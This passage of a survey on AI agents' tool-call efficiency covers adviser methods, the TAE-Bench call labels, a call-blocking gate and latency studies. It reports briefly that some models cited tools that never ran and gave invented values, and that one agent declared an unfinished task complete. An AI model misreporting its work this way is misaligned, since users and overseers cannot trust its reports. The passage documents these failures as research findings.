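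Their own method, VoS, is trained on the alternative endings to predict how much a message at each step would change the final score. It intervenes only if the predicted gain passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that VoS would disturb no more than a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. Success or task score rose in all 12 combinations of agent, test set and mode of use, by an average of 7.8 points, but the gains varied widely. When VoS could wait for the run to finish and then return to an earlier step, the Qwen agent's score rose from 52.5% to 78.4% on ALFWorld, but only from 65.5% to 66.5% on AppWorld. Intervening once in every run lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points.

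Advice based on past failures was the most effective single kind of message, ahead of the next action from a stronger model. Knowing how the agent tends to fail may help more than general ability. VoS requires the agent's token probabilities and thousands of reruns for each agent and type of task, which makes it hard to use with a commercial model. Returning to an earlier step works only if the agent's actions can be undone.

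### Who decides when to ask

In the usual adviser arrangement, the main agent must notice when it needs help, and models judge this poorly. A better adviser can't fix that problem. In Lehrburger's insurance test, the agents decided correctly when they consulted the adviser, and their mistakes were on borderline claims that they decided alone.

Stronger instructions to consult the adviser don't solve this for every agent. Anthropic found that reminding Haiku 4.5 early in the run, if it hadn't yet consulted the adviser, raised its success rate by about 7 points. The same reminder made no measurable difference to Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's results. On tasks where the agent normally waited until its seventh turn or later to consult, a reminder before the second turn coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the adviser had too little to read. A stricter rule, to consult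 before changing any file, raised Haiku's score by about 7.5 points on coding but lowered it by about 4 on web browsing.

Ordinary software can make the decision instead when the task has a warning sign that is easy to check. Lehrburger suggests a payout above a certain amount or a fraud score in a middle band. Where no such sign exists, a learned controller like ARIA can decide, but it must first be trained on graded tasks from the same kind of work.

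*Transformer Copilot* (Zou, Ban and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the main model never has to ask for help or follow written advice. A second network, the copilot, learns from a record of the main model's mistakes during training and then corrects the main model's output probabilities at every token. If the main model gives the wrong digit a probability of 45% and the right one 40%, the copilot might subtract 15 points from the first and add 20 to the second, so that the right digit becomes the more likely one. But the copilot runs even for tokens the main model would have got right, and it needs access to the main model's internal states, which companies that sell models through an interface don't provide.

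## What recorded runs show about useful and wasted calls

Most of the experiments so far change something about the agent, such as its tools, training or adviser, and compare the scores. Researchers can also work out what each call contributed by studying the record of a complete run, which lists every call and result in order.

### How TAE-Bench labels a call

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, did this for 27 models on TAE-Bench, a set of 191 long tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. Every model used the same software and the same 27 tools, and a program checked the final result.

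The researchers judged the calls against the evidence each task requires. Three people solved every task independently, and the team combined their findings into an evidence graph for each task. Each node is a fact, an intermediate result or a required state of the files, and has an automatic test for whether a call has produced it. Links show which nodes support which. In one expense audit, a receipt and the policy's rule on alcohol both support classifying a claim as alcohol. The graphs average 62 nodes, but an agent doesn't have to cover them all, because different solutions use different nodes.

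Software then gives each call one label. A call that fails is an error. A call with the same tool and arguments as an earlier successful call is a repeat. A call is effective if it is the first to produce something in the graph, or if it prepared for a call that did. Any other call is redundant.

A preparatory call counts as effective only if it can be traced to a later call that returns a new fact. If an agent writes a script, runs it and finds a new fact in the output file, all three calls are effective. Writing a script that the agent never runs does not count. The table applies these rules to an invented audit of one receipt.

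| Call | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. List the folder, which reveals the receipt's file name | Effective (prepares call 3) |
| 2. Open the receipt with a mistyped path | Error |
| 3. Read the total from the receipt | Effective |
| 4. Read the reimbursement policy | Effective |
| 5. Read the policy again with the same arguments | Repeat |
| 6. Enlarge the receipt and read the same total | Redundant |
| 7. Write a script that applies the policy to the total | Effective (prepares call 8) |
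| 8. Run the script, which gives the approved amount | Effective |

Five of the eight calls are effective, so the run has an effective rate of 62.5%. A model's overall rate is the average over the tasks it solved. Call 6 might have been sensible if the photograph was blurred, but a call that obtains a known fact again does not count as effective, even if it uses a different tool.

In one pair of recorded runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both reached the right answer, so a test that scored only the answers would rate the runs equally. Two of Sol's three calls (67%) brought new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek's fifteen (13%).

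Some of DeepSeek's other 13 calls may have been useful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a graph can leave out useful exploration, and they give no error rates for the labels. An agent can also misunderstand the result of an effective call. In three failed runs, the tool results were sound but the agent attached them to the wrong thing. One agent, for example, reported the uphill direction of a slope as its dip.

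### Fewer calls from better models

In routine tasks, the agent applies rules it is given, such as a reimbursement policy for receipts. In strategic tasks, it must also work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. The call counts in this table are averages over all runs, including failed ones.

| Model | Routine: solved | Calls | Effective | Strategic: solved | Calls | Effective |
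|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 14.7 | 81.8% | 65.1% | 26.2 | 52.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.2% | 18.6 | 72.1% | 60.5% | 24.8 | 50.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 14.9 | 79.9% | 51.2% | 23.9 | 60.6% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5% | 32.9 | 50.7% | 65.1% | 62.4 | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 17.8 | 75.6% | 60.5% | 34.2 | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.1% | 50.8 | 37.1% | 41.9% | 92.7 | 22.3% |
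| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.7% | 23.7 | 63.2% | 25.6% | 36.9 | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66.9% | 15.7 | 74.1% | 41.9% | 22.6 | 54.6% |

Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved the same number of strategic tasks, but Kimi made more than twice as many calls. The effective rates are harder to compare because each model's rate covers only the tasks it solved. On strategic tasks, Sol's rate was 60.6% across 22 solved tasks and Astra's was 52.4% across 28, but Astra's 28 may include harder tasks.

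Liu and colleagues therefore also compared models on tasks both had solved. They found 22 pairs of models from the same company with at least 30 shared successes and a gap of at least five points in overall accuracy. The more accurate model made fewer calls in 19 of these pairs and had a higher effective rate in 19. The pairs overlap, so they aren't 22 independent tests, but the pattern is strong. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, whose accuracy gap was just under five points, are an exception. Haiku solved nine more tasks overall but averaged 21.6 calls to Sonnet's 14.4 on the 95 tasks both solved.

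On 102 tasks that both models completed, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro averaged 28.5 calls and the weaker MiMo-V2.6-Flash averaged 33.1. Both made nearly the same number of effective calls, 14.8 for Pro and 15.2 for Flash. Pro used fewer calls mainly because it made fewer redundant ones, which accounted for 82% of the difference. Repeats and errors accounted for only 8%, so software that blocked exact repeats would have closed little of the gap.

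### Why rounds predict tokens better than calls

A round is one reply from the model, which may contain several calls or none. For each of the 27 models, Liu and colleagues predicted the number of tokens a task would use, once from the number of rounds and once from the number of calls. On tasks not used to fit the predictions, rounds typically explained 93.5% of the variation in token use (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 79.0% for calls, and rounds were the better predictor for every model.

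This happens because each round resends the earlier text, as described at the start. In the earlier example, fetching ten web pages one at a time used 170,500 input tokens. If the agent requested all ten pages in one reply, it would send 3,000 tokens and then 28,000, a total of 31,000 for the same ten calls. In the typical model's fit, doubling the number of rounds roughly tripled the tokens.

Terra made more calls than Astra on routine tasks but used fewer tokens, 224,000 against 331,000, because it averaged about two calls per round. In an audit of 32 receipts, four models all succeeded in very different ways:

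| Model | Calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 50 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 73 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85 | 58 |

Sol combined the receipts into four sheets before reading them, while Terra sent 32 separate text-reading calls in two rounds.

Token totals can also overstate differences in price. On the 158 tasks that Astra and Terra both solved, Astra used about 65,000 more tokens per task, but it also read about 69,000 more from the cache, and cached tokens are much cheaper.

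### Leading on routine tasks and trailing on strategic ones

Astra, Terra and Sol each solved 138 of the 148 routine tasks, but they solved 28, 26 and 22 of the 43 strategic ones, respectively. Haiku solved 16 more routine tasks than Sonnet but seven fewer strategic ones, so their ranking by total score would depend on the mix of tasks.

On routine tasks, an agent does well by opening every file and applying the rule each time. Haiku's extra calls may have helped it on these tasks, though Liu and colleagues don't trace the cause. On strategic tasks, more calls don't help an agent that is testing the wrong idea. Each useful call also depends more on the previous result, so agents can send fewer calls together. In successful runs on routine tasks, the typical model sent 47% of its calls in rounds with several calls, compared with 18% on strategic tasks.

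In one strategic task, agents had to identify a geometric solid from a picture. Kimi-K3 made 64 calls and failed. It had found only one shortest path between two points on the visible faces, but it submitted a shape that it had calculated to have 2,002 such paths. Kimi-K3.1-Pro built each candidate shape in full and projected it back onto the picture. The correct shape's projection typically missed the visible faces by 2 pixels, and the others missed by about 13. Kimi-K3.1-Pro needed 35 calls, only eight of which were effective according to the graph. Kimi-K3 had five effective calls, so the better test mattered more than the amount of evidence.

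### A forced answer before and after each call

*ToolGate* measures usefulness differently, by having the agent pick an answer just before and just after each tool call. The agent was Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that reads images and text, and it answered multiple-choice questions about pictures with tools for reading text, finding objects, cropping and similar jobs. Across 15,782 calls, the answer went from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases, went from right to wrong in 9.9%, and stayed the same in 78.3%.

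The net gain was about two right answers per 100 calls. One cause of the harm is that the agent trusts its tools too much. In a separate test with objects that were plainly in the picture, the agent was 99% sure an object was there when told that a detector had found it, but only 14% sure when falsely told that the detector had found nothing. Telling the agent to distrust tools that contradict the picture raised the 14% only to 46%.

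The 78.3% figure overstates the waste because it is based only on whether a call changes the agent's next answer. Suppose an agent crops a distant shop sign and then runs a text reader on the crop. Cropping alone doesn't change the agent's answer, so it counts as having no effect, and all the credit goes to the text reader. TAE-Bench would credit both calls. A call that only makes the agent surer of a right answer also counts as having no effect.

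*ToolGate* also tests a small classifier, the gate, that can block calls. It reads the run so far and the proposed call, then either allows the call or skips it and notifies the agent. The researchers trained the gate to allow calls like those that had changed a wrong answer to a right one in runs that ended correctly.

| Agent and gate | Accuracy | Calls per question | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
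| Qwen3-VL-30B, no gate | 70.83% | 2.73 | 100% |
| Gate trained on other question sets | 71.15% | 1.00 | 64% |
| Gate trained on the same question sets | 72.48% | 1.02 | 67% |
| Same, but the gate sees only which tool it is | 72.14% | 1.34 | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no gate | 75.22% | 1.34 | 100% |
| Gate trained on other question sets | 75.30% | 0.20 | 69% |

Blocking most calls cut token use by about a third and left average accuracy about the same. If many of the blocked calls had been preparation for useful ones, accuracy should have fallen. So the undercount was probably small in these tests, or the agent found another way to the answer. Some losses may not show in the averages. On both sets of very high-resolution pictures, where cropping should matter most, the larger agent scored 1.2 to 1.4 points lower with the gate, a difference of only about ten questions in each set.

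The 1.65-point gain from training on the same question sets deserves caution because the gate apparently learned from the test questions. For three of the five sets, the training data contains exactly as many runs as the set has questions. With the larger agent, the same kind of training lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

Instructing the agent to use tools sparingly worked less well. It cut calls only to 2.40 per question, saved 1% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

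### Skipped calls and ignored results

A record can also show that a model failed to make a call it needed. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that need a tool and 250 that don't, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. The tools returned invented values, such as an unexpected share price, that differed from what the model was likely to remember, so the final answer showed whether the model had used the result.

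| Model | Used the tool properly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Invented details | Called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
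| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

On the questions that needed a tool, the most common failure was not calling it, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which more often ignored the result. Apart from the two Llama models, no model ignored more than 6% of results. Models did worse in finance than in the other fields, perhaps because a share price memorized in training can conflict with the one the tool returns. Using the result was always right in this test, but real tools can return false results, and a model that never ignores a result will accept those too, as the image agent often did.

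Seventeen of the 19 models called an unneeded tool on fewer than 2% of questions, far less often than models in several earlier tests. Soni's instructions told the models when to call a tool and when to answer directly, which probably explains much of the difference. The result shows that most models can follow such a rule, but it doesn't show whether they would avoid needless calls without one.

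Two models that Soni left out of the ranking made no valid calls. Their answers still sometimes cited a tool by name and gave plausible values, so a user who saw only the answer could not tell that the tool had never run.

### Where the waiting time goes

The number of calls is a poor guide to how long a user waits. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) timed agents that answer questions by browsing websites. Fetching and processing a page typically took about six seconds, and web access accounted for up to 53.7% of the total time. With GPT-5-mini, which took longer to reason, that share was at most 23.5%. Both percentages come from small samples. For the desktop agents described earlier, clicks and keystrokes took less than 2% of the total time.

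The model's own speed varied even more. Over five days, the same request to Llama 3.1 405B took anywhere from 6.5 seconds to 450.

Bian and colleagues cut the time an agent spent waiting for the web by up to a factor of 3.2 without removing any calls. While the main model was still reasoning, a smaller model guessed which page it would request next and fetched it. The page was ready in advance 83% of the time on one set of questions and 54% on another. This method used extra computation and fetched some pages that the agent never read.

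In records of coding agents, a few slow calls account for most of the time spent on tools. *TraceLab* (2026) found an average of 16.8 seconds per call across Claude and Codex. For Claude, 70% of calls took under a second and accounted for less than 1% of tool time, while the 4.9% that took more than a minute accounted for 92%. Removing the quick calls would save almost no tool time, though it could save rounds of generation. Some of the slow calls may be builds or test suites that the agent needs.

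### Logs from real use

Logs from working agents cover far more runs than any test set, but they cover jobs unevenly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its coding agent and its public interface. Nearly half of agents' tool calls through the public interface were for software engineering. An average over such logs mostly reflects programmers' agents, which read files and run tests, and provides little information about the use of a calculator in an accounts department.

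Working logs also lack most of the information that made the labels in TAE-Bench possible. They don't include a list of the evidence each job required, and often don't record whether the result was right. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies for *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs don't necessarily provide enough evidence. For example, a log might show that an agent searched four times before answering, but not what it would have answered after one search.

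### Long runs and hard tasks

For every model in TAE-Bench, failed runs took more rounds on average than successful ones, typically twice as many. Kimi-K3 failed 31% of the tasks and used 77% of its tokens on them. Failed runs raise the cost-of-pass, but their length doesn't show that making many calls causes failure, because hard tasks need more calls and agents also fail them more often. Of the 43 strategic tasks, 28 averaged at least 50 calls per run, compared with 25 of the 148 routine ones.

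Task difficulty can make a helpful call look harmful. Suppose an agent handles 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Checking its work takes five extra calls and raises its chance of success from 85% to 95% on easy tasks and from 30% to 40% on hard ones. The agent checks its work on 20 of the easy tasks and 80 of the hard ones. It then succeeds in 51 of the 100 runs with a check and 74 of the 100 without. Someone who had only the logs might conclude that checking lowers the success rate by 23 points, although it raises the chance of success by 10 points on both easy and hard tasks.

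*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 108 tasks across 32 applications, such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. For most models, runs that contained a tool error succeeded less often than runs without one. But models that made more errors while running tools didn't have significantly lower success rates overall. The paper suggests that error messages can teach an agent how a tool works. Long runs are also more likely to include an error, whether or not errors do any damage. If each call fails 3% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 26% in a run of 10 calls and 70% in a run of 40.

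Some failures in Li and colleagues' records came from too few calls. Two agents left their work unfinished, though a count of calls might make them look efficient. One had to analyse pop singles for every year of the 1940s. After 66 turns it had finished only 1940, said the same steps would work for the other years, and declared the task complete. The other had to enter 116 tasks in a project tracker and entered 91.

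Comparing several runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but extra calls can still be a result of failure, because an agent that has already gone wrong may make more calls while it tries to recover. To find out whether calls are wasted, researchers have to change the calls and see what happens to the answers, as they did with the gate and with training that penalises calls.
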